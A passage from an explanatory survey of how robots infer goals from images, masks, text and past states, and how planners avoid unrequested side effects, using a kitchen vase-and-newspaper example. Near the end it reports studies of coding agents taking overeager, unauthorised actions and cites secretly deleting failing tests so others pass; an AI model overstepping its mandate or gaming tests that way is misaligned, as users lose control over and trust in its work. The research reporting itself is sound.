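More photographs don't solve the problem with the vase, though. Suppose the robot records an object as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The vase and the newspaper are both 0 in all five photographs, so both have zero variance and the formula divides by zero. A working system needs a minimum variance, say 0.01. With that minimum, leaving either object in the kitchen adds a penalty of 1 / (2 × 0.01) = 50, so the robot has as much reason to throw out the vase as the newspaper.

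The owner took all five photographs before buying the vase, so it was bound to be absent. The method can't distinguish a feature that stays the same because the owner insists on it from one that had no chance to vary. Fifty photographs from before the purchase would lead to the same wrong answer, with more apparent support. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because all four blocks were always present.

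One recent photograph that includes the vase would reduce the advantage of removing it from 50 to 2.4. The vase would then be present in one image out of six, with an average of 1/6 and a variance of 5/36, so the penalty would be 2.5 for keeping it and 0.1 for removing it. But the owner would have to know to provide this photograph.

The examples in *DegustaBot* also don't separately record which objects were unavailable. Each one lists the objects someone placed on the table and the order in which they placed them, so a missing candle could mean either that the person didn't want one or that none was available.

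Nasiriany and colleagues also have a version that starts from a single goal state, which is closer to the owner's situation. It learns from pairs of states. One member of each pair is a final goal, g, and the other is a state in which the robot has completed some sub-task on the way to that goal, such as putting one block in place. The method fits a Gaussian to the pairs and uses it to predict which states complete the sub-task for a new goal. The average of those states is

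μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (g − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average sub-task state and the average goal, Σ₂₂ is the covariance of the goals, and Σ₁₂ describes how the sub-task states vary with the goals. If the red block always matches its position in the goal and the others do not, the prediction will follow the goal only for the red block. In simulated tasks with blocks, furniture parts and objects on a flat surface, this version completed more sub-tasks than VICE or an agent that aimed directly at the final state, including for goals it had not seen in training.

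A household robot could learn from similar pairs if it recorded, for each earlier job, the photograph it received and the kitchen the owner accepted. It might find that mugs usually ended up where the photograph showed them, while new ornaments stayed where they were. In the experiments, the researchers chose which object each sub-task concerned, but the kitchen robot would have to rely on the owner's corrections. An early correction might come after the robot had thrown something away.

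### Working out what somebody must have done

A robot can consider how much work went into the scene instead of what varies. Shah and colleagues based an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, on their idea that a lived-in room reflects its occupants' wishes. The algorithm takes a single state, s₀, of an environment where a person called Alice has been living, and tries to infer what she wants.

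The designer first chooses some features of a state, f(s), such as the number of broken vases. The algorithm assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, θᵀf(s), and has to find the weights θ. For any θ, it can calculate how Alice would probably behave. She usually takes the action that leads to the most reward, but she chooses almost at random when the alternatives are about equally good.

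Now take one complete past, τ, which consists of a starting state and everything that happened between then and the present. Its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(start) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

where P describes how the world responds to an action and π is the probability that Alice chooses that action. The robot did not see any of this, so the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state:

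p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every τ that ends in s₀

It then searches for the θ that makes the present state most probable, with a mild preference for small weights. To improve θ, it calculates how changing the weights would affect the probability of each past, then averages these effects, giving more influence to pasts that are more likely given s₀. In a small grid world, dynamic programming can compute this average over every possible past. The algorithm then adds the inferred reward to the designer's specified reward, and the robot plans to maximise the total.

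In the simplest test, the designer tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, many of her likely paths would have gone through it, so an intact vase is more probable if she dislikes broken ones. The algorithm therefore gives broken vases a negative weight, and the robot goes around the vase.

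Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two impact penalties. One penalises any change in the features from their starting values, and the other, relative reachability, penalises making states harder to reach.

| Test | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
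| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, task fully stated | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, task partly stated | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the starting state is known |

In the train test, the robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, a basket that had started out empty held two apples. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot went on harvesting.

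The battery tests are the closest to the kitchen example because they include a change that Alice wants. A toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries at the start, and now there is one and the train is running. Alice wants the robot to keep the train running and go to the purple door, but in the hard version the designer's reward covers only the door. Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect, so the robot lets the train stop, which is a wrongful refusal. The past-simulating algorithm infers that Alice put the missing battery in the train, so the robot delivers the remaining one when the train needs it.

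The algorithm succeeds partly by luck. It also infers that Alice dislikes having spare batteries, since wanting to get rid of batteries and wanting to run the train would have led to nearly the same actions. This does no harm in the test because both wishes lead the robot to use the battery. In a house where someone kept spare batteries for a smoke alarm, a robot with the same inferred reward might use them up.

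The last test shows a limit of the method. The vase is far from the route between Alice's known starting point and her destination, but it lies in the robot's path. Alice would not have broken it whether or not she cared about vases, so its condition provides no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walks through it. When Shah and colleagues instead treat all starting states as equally probable, the robot avoids the vase. Some of the possible pasts then begin at the purple door, and Alice's shortest route from there goes through the vase, so finding it intact is evidence that she cared about it. Knowing less about the past gives a better result here because the algorithm covers more ways the vase could have been broken.

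The assumed length of the past matters too. If the algorithm assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns little. If it assumes too long a past, it still tends to identify what the robot should avoid, because the longer a vase survives, the stronger the evidence that someone cares about it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because two apples in 100 steps suggest that Alice has little interest in apples.

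### From a lived-in room to a chosen photograph

Shah and colleagues apply their method to the room in which the robot starts, which nobody has chosen as a goal. One could try to apply it to the kitchen by treating the photograph as the state people started from and the present kitchen as the state they ended with. That would protect the vase, but people also put the mug and the newspaper on the table, so the inferred reward would count against both requested changes.

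This conflict is built into the method. People give a robot a task because they want it to change a state they have arranged themselves, so the specified reward will differ from the inferred one in predictable ways. The algorithm adds the two rewards together, with a weight that the researchers tuned. They suggest separating Alice's own task from the conditions she maintains in the background, such as unbroken vases, but they don't have a method for doing so. They also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

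The method is more useful for the scene in the photograph. Somebody must have put the mug on the shelf. If a newspaper arrives most mornings, keeping the table clear also takes regular work. The chair has to stand somewhere, so its position is weak evidence of what anyone wanted. The absence of a vase took no work, because there was no vase to remove. This gives the robot a reason to treat the newspaper and the vase differently, which the five photographs alone did not.

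However, the original algorithm needs hand-coded features and exact knowledge of how the world works. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, relaxed both assumptions. Their version, Deep RLSP, learns its features by training a network to compress and reconstruct states. It also trains networks to run events backwards, by predicting which action came before a state and what the previous state was. From s₀ it simulates a set of possible pasts. It then starts again from the beginning of those pasts and simulates forwards, using behaviour that suits its current estimate of θ. It changes θ according to

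(average features in the backward runs) − (average features in the forward runs)

If the current θ gives broken vases a higher reward, the forward runs will break the vase, but the backward runs can't contain a broken vase because the vase is intact in s₀. The update therefore lowers the reward for breaking it.

In a physics simulator, the algorithm learned from a single snapshot to balance a two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg, although it sometimes fell over. At running forwards, it scored 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 13,236. A much simpler method, which only rewards the agent for resembling the snapshots, scored 6,466 from one snapshot. The simpler method also did better at running backwards, scoring 12,443 to the algorithm's 5,730. But it couldn't balance a pole or reproduce the front-leg balance, and it failed in several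 of the original grid worlds.

Rewarding resemblance is close to the literal reading, and these results suggest that it works well when a snapshot contains little besides the task. A snapshot of the simulated half-cheetah running, for example, shows nothing left over from earlier, unrelated events. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a network free to learn any reward from one state would probably learn to reward only that exact state. The algorithm avoids this only because it has separate features to weigh against each other, so it cannot infer that the owner is indifferent to the vase unless "vase" is already one of those features.

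Deep RLSP still requires a simulator of the environment, and its networks for running events backwards were hard to train well enough. The grid-world experiments again used hand-coded features, because nothing in the data marked a particular door as important. A simulator for the kitchen would have to include people who go shopping and read newspapers. The method also assumes that one person produced the whole scene, but one member of a household may have bought the vase and another may want to keep the newspaper.

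### Which photographs the owner could have chosen

The owner also selected this photograph, and the selection is evidence in its own right. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general way to interpret such evidence. They treat almost anything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options, C, even when nobody has listed the options. If r(c) is the reward of the outcome that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

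P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C, and β is higher for people who choose more reliably. Demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching the robot off all fit this pattern, with different options in each case. Jeon and colleagues also include the state of the room, as one of all the states in which Alice could have left it.

In the kitchen example, suppose the options are the photographs on the owner's phone, and r(c) includes a bonus w if the vase is absent. If the owner took all the photographs before buying the vase, every option gets the bonus. The factor exp(βw) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probability that the owner chooses this photograph is therefore the same whatever they think of the vase, and we can't infer anything about w from the choice.

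The result changes if the robot is wrong about the options. Suppose it believes that the phone also holds an equally good photograph with the vase in it, and that βw is 2 for an owner who wants the vase gone. Such an owner would choose the photograph without the vase 88% of the time, against 50% for an owner who doesn't care. The robot would then take the choice as evidence that the owner wants the vase gone, although the other photograph never existed. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on unstated options carries this risk.

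A robot would read too much into the owner's use of an old photograph if it ignored the effort of taking a new one with the vase in it, since the owner would have had to tidy the kitchen first. The owner could also have given a short instruction. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the kind of guidance a person chooses is itself informative, and here it gives some support to the literal reading, because someone who wanted only two things changed might just say so. The choice of a photograph therefore suggests a longer list of changes, but it doesn't indicate whether the vase is on that list.

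### The newspaper and the vase in numbers

A small calculation brings the scene's history and the choice of photograph together. For each object, let the prior probability that the owner wants it gone be 0.3. If they do, assume that it is certain to be absent from the photograph. If they don't care, it is absent with probability q. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that its absence was wanted:

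P(wanted | absent) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

Suppose a newspaper is usually on the table when the owner doesn't clear it away, so q is 0.2. The probability that the owner wants it gone rises to 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68. The vase did not exist yet, so its q is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3 / 1 = 0.30. These numbers are illustrative, but the same prior and the same visible evidence give different answers because q differs. How sure the robot should be before it acts is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each error would do.

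Everything that separates the two objects here comes from q, which is a claim about the past.

| Object | What the robot believes about the past | q | Probability that the owner wants it gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | A paper usually lies on the table | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Newspaper | The owner rarely buys one | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Vase | The owner bought it after taking the photograph | 1 | 0.30 |
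| Vase | It is equally likely to be old or new | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Vase | The owner has had it for years, usually on the table | 0.1 | 0.81 |

A robot that wrongly believes the vase is old would be more confident about throwing it away than about taking out the newspaper. In the row where the robot is unsure, q is the average of its values for a new vase (1) and an old one (0.1).

The value of q also depends on how the robot describes the object. Today's newspaper did not exist when the owner took the photograph either. If the robot considers only this newspaper, q is 1 and the probability is 0.30, the same as for the vase. It gets 0.68 only by treating today's paper as one of a series that was already arriving at the time. That is sensible for newspapers, but treating the vase the same way could put it at risk in a house that has always had other vases.

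With this model, extra photographs help with the newspaper. If it is absent from five photographs taken on unrelated days, an indifferent owner would produce that result with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and the probability that its absence was wanted rises above 0.999. For the vase, the corresponding calculation is 1⁵, which is still 1, so the probability stays at 0.30. The robot can therefore avoid the mistake it made with the goal distribution if it knows when the vase arrived. Five photographs from the same morning would provide little more evidence than one.

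A wanted absence does not always show, though the single-photograph figure of 0.68 assumes that it does. Lindner and colleagues mention a man whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. If an owner who wants newspapers gone clears them only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56.

The 0.30 for the vase is just the prior, and a more realistic prior would differ by object. With 0.9 for a newspaper and 0.02 for a vase, the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02. These results depend mostly on general knowledge about households, which the robot could improve on with facts about this kitchen. If it has its own dated images of the room, it can look up when the vase first appeared and compare that with the date of the photograph.

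## Marking the request with a mask or a few words

The owner knows which changes they want, so the robot does not have to infer them all from the kitchen's history. The owner could mark the mug and the newspaper, or add a short instruction. Whether this protects the vase depends on how the robot treats everything the owner leaves unmarked.

### What a mask does to the goal cost

A mask marks the regions, objects or features of an image that count towards the goal. To apply one, write the goal cost as a sum over features and give each feature a weight:

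cost = Σᵢ mᵢ (zᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is feature i of the predicted outcome, gᵢ is the same feature of the goal image, and mᵢ is 1 if the owner marked the feature and 0 if not. DOCK works similarly, measuring progress only inside one object's outline.

Suppose again that each difference in the kitchen adds one unit to the cost, but the owner marks only the mug. The cost now starts at one and falls to zero when the mug reaches the shelf. Throwing the vase away no longer lowers the cost, so the robot has no reason to do it.

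The vase still isn't safe, because the planner now assigns the same penalty whether it is on the table or in pieces. If the planner also adds 0.01 for each second of work, and the route through the vase is two seconds shorter, breaking the vase lowers the total penalty by 0.02. The zero weight in effect authorises every change to the vase. This is useful for the chair, which the robot can push aside without penalty, but the mask gives the chair and the vase the same weight. The owner could also mark the things that must stay as they are, but the list would have to include everything the robot might hit.

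Another way to protect the unmarked features is to give them a target of their own, taken from the current scene. Let sᵢ be feature i of the kitchen when the robot starts:

cost = Σᵢ mᵢ (zᵢ − gᵢ)² + Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)(zᵢ − sᵢ)²

Because each mᵢ is either 0 or 1, this is the ordinary distance to a composite goal, which takes its marked features from the photograph and the rest from the kitchen as it is now. If the owner marks the mug and the newspaper, the composite includes the vase, and breaking it adds one unit. (The second sum is a simple impact penalty with the starting state as its baseline.)

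However, the composite also shows the chair in front of the shelf. The distance starts at two, rises to three when the robot moves the chair, and reaches zero only if the robot puts the chair back afterwards. A planner that looks only a few actions ahead may never move the chair, leaving the mug on the table.

The newspaper does not appear in the photograph, so the owner has to draw the mask over the part of the table where it lies now. That region will match the photograph as soon as it is bare, even if the robot has only slid the newspaper further along the table. If the vase stands inside the marked region, the goal again requires the vase to be gone. Even if it stands outside, its absence from the photograph can slightly affect the marked patches when the encoder computes each patch partly from the others.

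### Masks that follow the target object

A mask can also replace the goal image. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues trained robots to approach an object marked by a mask in the camera image (*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The mask is an extra black-and-white channel with a filled box over the target, and software redraws it at every step. The researchers produced masks from the simulator's record of object positions, by filtering for colour, and by using two pretrained detectors, Detic and Grounding DINO, which can find objects they were not specifically trained to recognise.

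They compared the mask with four other ways to specify the target: a close-up picture, a code number, an encoded text description and the exact position. The agents controlled two kinds of simulated arm and trained on 15 everyday objects, with five more held back for testing. Agents with a mask brought the gripper within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials, for both familiar and new objects. Agents that knew the exact position did so in about 99%. The picture, the code and the text description all led to slow, poor learning, probably because an agent with a picture must learn to find the matching object, whereas the mask already shows where it is.

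The mask can supply the reward as well. With the camera mounted on the arm, the box grows as the gripper approaches. If p is the fraction of the image that the box covers, the reward is

2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

which rises steeply while the box is small. In a harder task, the agent had to pick up an object and lift it 30 cm. Here it received the mask reward only when the target was between the gripper's fingers in the image. Nine of 11 training runs produced an agent that succeeded more than 90% of the time, against two of 11 when the agent used exact positions and a reward based on distance.

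Masks also worked on physical arms, as long as the detector was reliable. An arm trained in simulation and guided by Grounding DINO came within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96% of trials and of new ones in 92%. When Shahriar and colleagues trained another arm from scratch, it learned the task with Detic but not with Grounding DINO, which often put boxes around the wrong things in that setup. The agent then pursued the reward from those false boxes, just as the kitchen robot would go to the vase if the detector boxed it by mistake.

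Like the masked cost, neither these success rates nor the pick-up reward accounts for what happens to the other objects on the table. A reaching trial counted as a success if the gripper got close enough to the target in time. The pick-up reward has terms for reaching, touching and lifting the target, but none for knocking anything else over. It also subtracts 1.1 at every step, which favours short routes.

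### Using words to choose what the model represents

A person can type a few words instead of drawing a mask. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfigWM, a planner that takes a goal image and a short task query such as "red ball". Each training example for its encoder has a cluttered image, a query, and a clean version of the image that keeps only the queried object and its context, such as the walls of a room. The encoder learns to produce the encoding of the clean version from the cluttered image and the query. The planner then encodes the current view and the goal image with the same query and minimises the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. Both encodings should omit objects outside the query.

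The researchers tested ConfigWM on three simulated tasks, adding up to eight moving distractors that resembled the target but had different colours. They compared it with a version that used a general-purpose encoder and no query. They trained each model with the same number of distractors as in its test. The table gives success rates.

| Task | With query, no distractors | With query, eight distractors | No query, no distractors | No query, eight distractors | Random actions |
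|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball between rooms | 97.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 52.7% | 30.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 49.3% | 36.0% | 58.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Move a cube with an arm | 83.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

With eight distractors, the version without a query did no better than random actions on two of the three tasks. The query helped on all three, although random actions already solve about half of the cube trials. The query can also hurt performance. With no distractors, ConfigWM did worse at pushing the block than the version without a query. An earlier method, LeWM, did much better than either, at 81.3%.

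The words have to name the right object. When Shen and colleagues replaced the query with one that named another object in the scene, the average success rate with one to eight distractors fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, barely above the 29.1% for random actions.

None of this shows that the vase would be safe. The researchers added the distractors only to the images, not to the simulator, so the agent could not have hit one. ConfigWM may even make the vase harder to protect than a masked cost does. With a masked cost, the planner's prediction can still include the vase, and the designer can add a separate penalty for breaking it. ConfigWM is designed to leave unqueried objects out of its prediction, so a penalty calculated from that prediction could not register damage to the vase. The prediction could also omit the chair, and the robot would then plan a route straight through it.

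A version of the encoder for real photographs has a similar gap. To make training examples, a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) chose objects irrelevant to a task, and an image editor inserted them into the photographs. After training, a simple classifier's average precision at locating the inserted objects from the encodings fell from 0.55 to 0.37, while its score for task-relevant regions barely changed. But the instructions for making the examples ruled out placing an object in the path of the task's motion, so the training data leave out irrelevant objects that are in the way, like the vase. The test also didn't include a robot planning with the encodings.

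### Editing the current view

The composite goal can also be an actual picture. The robot photographs the kitchen as it is now, and an image generator changes only what the instruction mentions. The photo already includes the vase and the afternoon light, so if the edit is perfect, only two of the six differences remain, the mug and the newspaper.

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, built a generator of this kind, SGE-Goal, by fine-tuning openly available image editors. It works in three steps. Pretrained detectors find the objects that the instruction names and outline them in a first mask. A fine-tuned network then predicts a second mask, which shows where those objects should end up. Another network paints the goal image using both masks. During training, this last network incurs a penalty for changing anything outside them:

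L = (1/N) ‖(Î − I) ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

Here I is the current image, Î is the generated one, M is the two masks combined, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and N is the number of values in the image. The penalty has the same form as the second sum in the composite cost. It applies only in training, so the generator can still alter the rest of the picture, though it tends not to.

The researchers gave the generated images to existing robot controllers in simulation. Their main tests used CALVIN, a simulated tabletop, with a controller that also received the instruction. In the longer tasks, each generated image became the starting point for the next edit, so mistakes could accumulate. The table gives success rates for one of the two editors they fine-tuned and for Gemini 3 Pro Image, a commercial editor from Google.

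| Source of the goal image | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True image of the end state | 73.6% | Not tested |
| SGE-Goal with both masks | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| SGE-Goal without the second mask | 60.1% | 3.5% |
| SGE-Goal without either mask | 50.7% | 1.1% |
| The same editor before fine-tuning | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |

For a single step, the generated images were almost as useful as real ones. Fine-tuning without masks barely helped, so the gain came from specifying where the object is and where it should go. No variant drops only the penalty for outside changes, so the penalty's separate contribution is unclear.

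Other tests were less encouraging. With a second controller, SGE-Goal's success rate was 29.2% for one step and 0% for five steps. In a simulator whose results correlate well with results on physical robots, its two versions reached 8.3% and 10.4%, against 12.5% for Gemini. Gemini succeeded in two more of the 96 episodes than the better version did.

Chatterjee and colleagues also describe the generator's failures. Told to move a yellow duck hidden in a box, it outlined a yellow pepper. It placed a fork on a pot when told to put it to the left. In one picture it added a magenta block that didn't exist, and in another it left the target where it was and changed only the arm. The last mistake would lead to a wrongful refusal, because the goal image lacks the requested change. Outlining the wrong object could lead to a wrongful authorisation, since the robot might then move something nobody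 mentioned.

Success rates are a poor guide to such harm. The researchers scored images from nine generators on 15 qualities and compared the scores with the controllers' success. On CALVIN, success correlated strongly with choosing the right object and destination (0.87 to 0.95), but much more weakly with removing objects that the instruction didn't mention (0.08 to 0.43) and inventing new ones (0.05 to 0.25). A controller can put the mug on the shelf even if the goal image has lost the vase, and it will score well if the test checks only the mug.

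Some of these errors should be easy to catch. The edited picture starts from the current view, with the same camera and light, so any difference outside the masks must come from the generator. The robot could paste the original pixels back there, though this would leave a few odd shadows. A missing vase would reappear unless it stood inside a mask or the generator had outlined the wrong object.

An edited picture also goes out of date. If someone puts a cup on the table after the edit, the cup is missing from the goal, just as the vase was missing from the old photograph. The robot should edit a new view whenever the scene changes.

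### Naming only the relations that matter

With a text goal, the user doesn't need a picture of the finished scene. In *Affordance-Based Manipulation Planning with Text Goals and Sim-to-Real Generalisation*, Arnold, Karashima and colleagues (2026) replaced the goal images of an earlier planner with sentences because they found images inconvenient in practice. A user might write that the small ball is on the right of the large cube. The user then marks both objects with points in the current view and chooses from outlines proposed by software. A prediction network tracks the outlines through each candidate plan, even when one object hides another. This avoids a weakness of goal images, which may not show that one object is inside another.

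A matching network compares each predicted state with each sentence and gives a score between 0 and 1. The score for the whole goal is the lowest of these:

score = minₖ match(predicted state, sentence k)

A plan therefore can't make up for one unmet condition by meeting another very well. On 25,764 test examples, the network judged 98% of the sentences correctly, but only 94% of those about one object resting on another.

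The matching network receives only the outlines of the named objects. If the owner writes "the mug is on the shelf", throwing the vase away neither raises nor lowers a plan's score. A person would assume that everything else should stay put, but the planner has no such rule. Its predicted images still show the vase, so a separate check could use them to look for unrequested changes.

The format also limits what the owner can ask for. The owner can state that the robot is holding an object, that one object is on another, that an object is in some part of the work surface, or that it lies in a certain direction from another object, but not that an object is gone. Unless the owner named somewhere to put the newspaper, the robot would leave it on the table.

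A sentence may also specify too little. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a goal image fixes the gap between two red blocks, which the instruction leaves open. In a longer building task, the blocks stayed in the planned arrangement with a series of generated goal images, while placement errors accumulated without them. Both examples are illustrations rather than measured comparisons. For the mug, a loose instruction is probably an advantage, because the owner is unlikely to mind where on the shelf it stands.

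Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much adding an edited image to the instruction helped their main controller. With the instruction alone, it succeeded in 59.0% of single steps and 0.2% of five-step tasks, compared with 73.1% and 30.9% when it also had the image. For another controller, which they trained themselves, success with only a goal image varied by 20 percentage points depending on which generator had made the image. Adding the instruction reduced that range to four points, because the controller mostly followed the words. Such a controller might leave a vase in place even if the generator had erased it by mistake, but the researchers did not test this.

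### What the person has to supply

Each method takes some work from the owner and leaves room for both errors.

| Method | What the person supplies | How wrongful authorisation can occur | How wrongful refusal can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on a goal image | A photograph and marks on it | The robot treats damage to unmarked things as permitted | The owner forgets to mark the newspaper |
| Mask that follows an object | The object's name, or a mark that software can track | The detector boxes the wrong object | The mask gives no destination, so the robot only reaches for the mug |
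| Task query with a goal image | A photograph and a few words | The planner ignores the vase and hits it | The query names the wrong object or leaves one out |
| Edited current view | An instruction | The generator removes or changes the vase | The generator leaves the mug on the table, or the planner won't move the chair |
| Text goal | Sentences and a few points on the image | The score takes no account of the vase | The vocabulary has no phrase for the request |

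All of these require the owner to know what they want changed, but only the edited view includes a target for the things the owner doesn't mention. It therefore protects the vase best, if the generator copies the rest of the scene correctly. It also gives the robot the strongest reason to leave the chair alone.

A controller that accepts only images can still follow an instruction in words if the generator first turns it into a picture. Chatterjee and colleagues tested their own controller with a goal image and no text. It succeeded in 34.7% and 35.6% of single steps with images from the two versions of SGE-Goal, and in 36.2% with true images of the end state. The generated images were nearly as useful as the true ones. Adding the instruction as text raised success rates with the same images by 13 to 15 percentage points, so the images did not fully replace the words.

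An owner without a generator could take a new photograph, cut out the mug and paste it onto the shelf, then paint over the newspaper. A rough edit might make the controller less reliable, but it would keep the vase in the goal. If the owner provides only the old photograph, a model with no language input has to rely on the kitchen's history and on general knowledge about newspapers and vases.

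## Permission for necessary steps and consequences

Suppose the robot knows exactly what the owner wants: the mug on the shelf and the newspaper out of the house. The authorised set already includes moving the chair, but the front door also has to open, and removing the newspaper will leave part of the table bare. It is hard to decide how far the set should extend beyond the request.

Researchers who test coding agents, which write and run software for a user, have the same difficulty. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it alters something or reads sensitive data. When the researchers removed the passage of the prompt that spelled out what was allowed, one agent, Claude Code, had to infer this from the request, and its overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

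### Four kinds of unrequested change

| Kind of change | In the kitchen | Test | Authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary step | Moving the chair away from the shelf | Every plan that meets the request includes it | Usually |
| Convenient step | Pushing the vase aside to save time | Some plan meets the request without it | No |
| Consequence of the request | The table is bare where the newspaper lay | Undoing it would undo the request | Yes |
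| Avoidable consequence of the method | Scratches on the floor from dragging the chair | Another way of taking the same step doesn't cause it | No |

The robot can put the chair back once the mug is on the shelf and still meet the request. It can't cover the bare part of the table with the newspaper again without failing the owner. The scratches are harder to classify because they result from a necessary step. Permission to move the chair doesn't include permission to drag it, so the robot has to test each effect of a step separately.

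*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) calls a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan that achieves the goal, and discretionary otherwise. It connects necessary side effects with landmarks, which *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines as facts that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task. "The chair is away from the shelf" is a landmark. *The More the Merrier* (2020) notes that planning researchers also apply the term to actions that every valid plan includes. To test whether moving the chair is necessary, the robot can delete from its model every action that moves the chair and then look for a plan. If a plan existed before the deletion and none exists after it, moving the chair is necessary.

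This test can be too strict. Suppose the robot could move the chair to the left or to the right. A plan can avoid either position by using the other, so neither is a landmark, and a robot that authorised only landmarks would leave the chair where it is. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts at least one of which must be true at some point. "Left or right" is a disjunctive landmark, and the robot needs permission for one of the two positions.

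The test also takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether any plan exists, and nobody knows a fast general method for either problem. Most programs that look for landmarks therefore find only some of them.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) use an AI judge to score coding agents on three criteria. The judge considers whether an action was necessary, whether it would surprise or annoy a reasonable user, and whether it crossed a limit the user had stated. Scores run from 1, for an agent that stayed within its mandate, to 10, the worst. A small necessary addition that the agent reports scores 2, and secretly deleting failing tests so that the rest pass scores 8. The other two criteria matter in the kitchen as well. If the owner had said not to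 touch the chair, moving it would still be necessary for the mug, but the robot would no longer have permission.

### Constraints on the whole plan and on its end

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, worked out two kinds of constraint for a planner that has to avoid harm while following orders. Let W₀ describe the world when the agent receives its command, Wⱼ the world after action j, and Wₙ the world at the end of the plan. Let C be a condition, such as "x is intact", and C(x) the same condition for one particular object. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every object x and every step j,

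if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wⱼ

The agent may never make the condition false, but it doesn't have to repair anything. A vase that was already broken can stay broken. Doing nothing satisfies every such constraint, so the constraints can't contradict one another. They override the goal, so the agent must refuse any request it can't meet without violating one.

The planner checks for violations before it adds an action to the plan. It compares each effect of the action with each constraint and gets one of three answers: the effect breaks the constraint, it doesn't, or it does so under some condition R. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent has to free disk space but may not delete a file unless a copy exists on tape. Deleting a file breaks the constraint under the condition that there is no copy. The planner then has four possible repairs:

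- It can *disavow* the effect if that effect was already true at the start.
- It can *confront* an effect that occurs only in certain circumstances, by making sure those circumstances don't arise. If the vase falls only when the robot reaches for the mug with its arm low, the planner adds the subgoal of raising the arm.
- It can *evade* the violation by making sure R is false after the action. For the file, that means copying it to tape first.
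- Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the same subgoal.

The check itself is cheap, because its time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

The weaker constraint, restore(C), concerns only the end of the plan. If G is the goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) when, for every object x,

if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wₙ, or G requires C(x) to be false

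The agent may open a drawer as long as it closes it again. The goal takes priority over restore but not over dont-disturb. The agent therefore doesn't put the mug back on the table, whereas some impact penalties lead an agent to undo a requested effect after it has collected the reward.

To satisfy restore constraints, Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then checks the plan's effects, adds a clean-up goal for each disturbance and tries to extend the plan to achieve it. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops it and tries the next. Cleaning can make a new mess, such as crumbs that fall from the counter to the floor, so the planner also checks the effects of the added actions.

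This order can fail because the planner might choose to drag the chair in the first phase and then be unable to remove the scratches in the second, although lifting the chair would have left none. Weld and Etzioni could make the planner reconsider its first choice, but it might then have to search every way of achieving the goal. They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, and suggest that most actions in a kitchen are easy to reverse. Breaking eggs for an omelette is an exception. For things the agent must use up, they propose a constraint to use as little as possible, though finding the plan that uses the least may again mean examining every plan.

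### Where the chair should go afterwards

With dont-disturb on the chair's position, the robot would refuse every action that moves the chair. It would then have no way to reach the shelf and would wrongly refuse to move the mug from the table. With restore, the robot moves the chair, puts the mug on the shelf and moves the chair back. The vase needs dont-disturb to keep it intact and restore for its position, in case the robot has to lift it out of the way.

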